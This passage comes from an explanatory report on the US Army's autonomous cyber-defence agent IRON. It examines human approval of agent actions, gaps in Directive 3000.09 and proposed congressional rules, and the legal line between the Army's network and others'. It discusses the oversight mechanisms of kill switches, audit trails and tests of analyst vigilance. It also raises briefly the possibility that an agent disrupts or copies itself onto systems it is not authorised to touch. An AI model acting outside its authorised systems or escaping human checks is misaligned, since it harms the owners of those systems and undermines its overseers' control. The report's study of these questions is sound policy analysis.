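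The Army may also struggle to find the analysts. The Pentagon's cyber workforce of about 240,000 is short of 24,000 people, according to *Pentagon elevates AI as a 'fundamental requirement' for cybersecurity staff training* (Vincent, 2026). Mark Gorak, the official who gave those figures, also said that training for every cybersecurity role would now include AI. Such training could teach analysts how agents tend to fail, but analysts would still need enough time to check the agents' work.

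Eubank and the critics seem to agree that people can't keep up with software. In April, Eubank asked how AI could free the Army from the limits of human speed, Breaking Defense reported. He sees slow human responses as a reason to give agents more freedom. Someone who distrusts the agents could instead conclude that they shouldn't take any action that a person can't check in time.

Approving everything in a hurry delays the response without providing much of a check. It would be better to ask people about fewer cases and give them more time for each. In Canale's simulated company, automatic containment cut reviews from 76 a day to six, but it also stopped fewer attacks.

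The Army could measure how well its own analysts check IRON by occasionally inserting a deliberately wrong request. If analysts refuse 60 of 100 such requests, officials can expect the approval step to stop roughly 60% of similar mistakes. They could then compare that benefit with the harm from waiting for approval.

### What US policy requires

The Pentagon's best-known rule on autonomy is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them.

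None of this applies to IRON, because the directive excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". It also excludes systems that aren't weapons, which probably include software that isolates the Army's own laptops. The 2023 version was still current policy in July 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

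Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for the directive, said in 2023 that he believed the exclusion dated from the original 2012 version. He said several other policies already governed the development and use of cyber systems, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*. So other rules still apply to IRON, but Horowitz didn't name them. In August, Pugh acknowledged "different levels of policy and legal questions" about autonomous agents in cyberspace but didn't list them.

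Even for weapons, the directive doesn't require a person to approve each action. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published before the 2023 update by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" had never appeared in Pentagon policy.

The directive also waives the senior review for certain operator-supervised weapons that defend bases against "time-critical or saturation attacks", such as a barrage of missiles. The Army makes a similar case for IRON, because it expects attacks to arrive faster than people can approve each response. But IRON would act far more often than a missile defence system, and each false alarm would interrupt the Army's own work.

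The directive also reproduces five ethical principles that the Pentagon adopted in 2020 and that are worded to cover all of the department's AI. One requires the department to be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways, and another requires methods that staff can audit. IRON's kill switch and audit trail would help to meet these two principles. It is less clear how strictly the department applies the principles to defensive software, since the directive itself only deals with weapons.

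Congress may add more rules. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would require autonomous systems to let humans supervise them, intervene or terminate, and take manual control. The Arms Control Association reports that the bill would also set up a record of failures and near misses. This could help the operators of a system like IRON, who might otherwise hear only about mistakes in their own unit. But the main provisions concern the use of force, so they may not cover IRON.

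The same bill would have the Pentagon's operational testing office check that the systems work against adversaries who adapt, although the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. In mid-October the rules were still only a proposal. The full House and the Senate committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*), but Congress had not agreed on a final text.

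#### The Army's own network and other people's

IRON raises fewer legal questions than an attacking agent because it is meant to work on the Army's own network. The Army decides who may use its computers and on what terms, and its analysts can already disconnect an infected laptop. Letting software make that decision raises questions about safety and responsibility, but does not change the Army's right to disconnect the laptop. US military doctrine has long distinguished defensive measures inside a network from responses outside it that affect other people's systems without their permission.

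The Army needs separate legal authority to operate outside its own network, because US computer crime law generally prohibits access without permission. Another country may regard an intrusion into computers on its territory as a violation of its sovereignty. In an armed conflict, the law of war requires the military to distinguish military targets from civilian ones, which is difficult when attackers work through hijacked computers that belong to uninvolved people.

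The slides for ECHOTRIBBLE show how quickly such questions could multiply. In one example that Stanciuc describes, the software starts on one laptop, finds a tablet and two desktop or laptop computers on the same network, and prepares a copy of itself for each. The devices could all have different owners.

The boundary isn't always obvious for a defensive system either. In October, Pugh said the Army would use agents to scale "network defense and disruption", Harper reported. Disruption could mean cutting off an intruder at the Army's firewall, which would keep IRON within its own network. It could also mean disabling the intruder's server, which would require a different legal basis, though none of IRON's publicly known functions would disable a server.

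Some computers that connect to the Army's network belong to contractors or allies. IRON could block their connections at the Army's end, but patching them or shutting them down would normally require the owner's agreement. The simplest safeguard would be to give IRON credentials that work only on systems the Army controls.
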